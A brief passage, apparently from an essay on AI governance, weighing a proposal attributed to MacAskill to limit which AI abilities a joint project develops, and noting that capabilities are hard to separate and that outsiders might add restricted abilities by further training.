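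This would give companies less reason to oppose a joint project, reduce the losses of states outside it, and leave fewer secrets to guard. It would also reduce the danger of concentrated power, since other developers would survive. But it requires separating abilities that often develop together. A model that writes ordinary software well may also be useful for AI research, and MacAskill accepts that outsiders might be able to add forbidden abilities to a permitted model by training it further.
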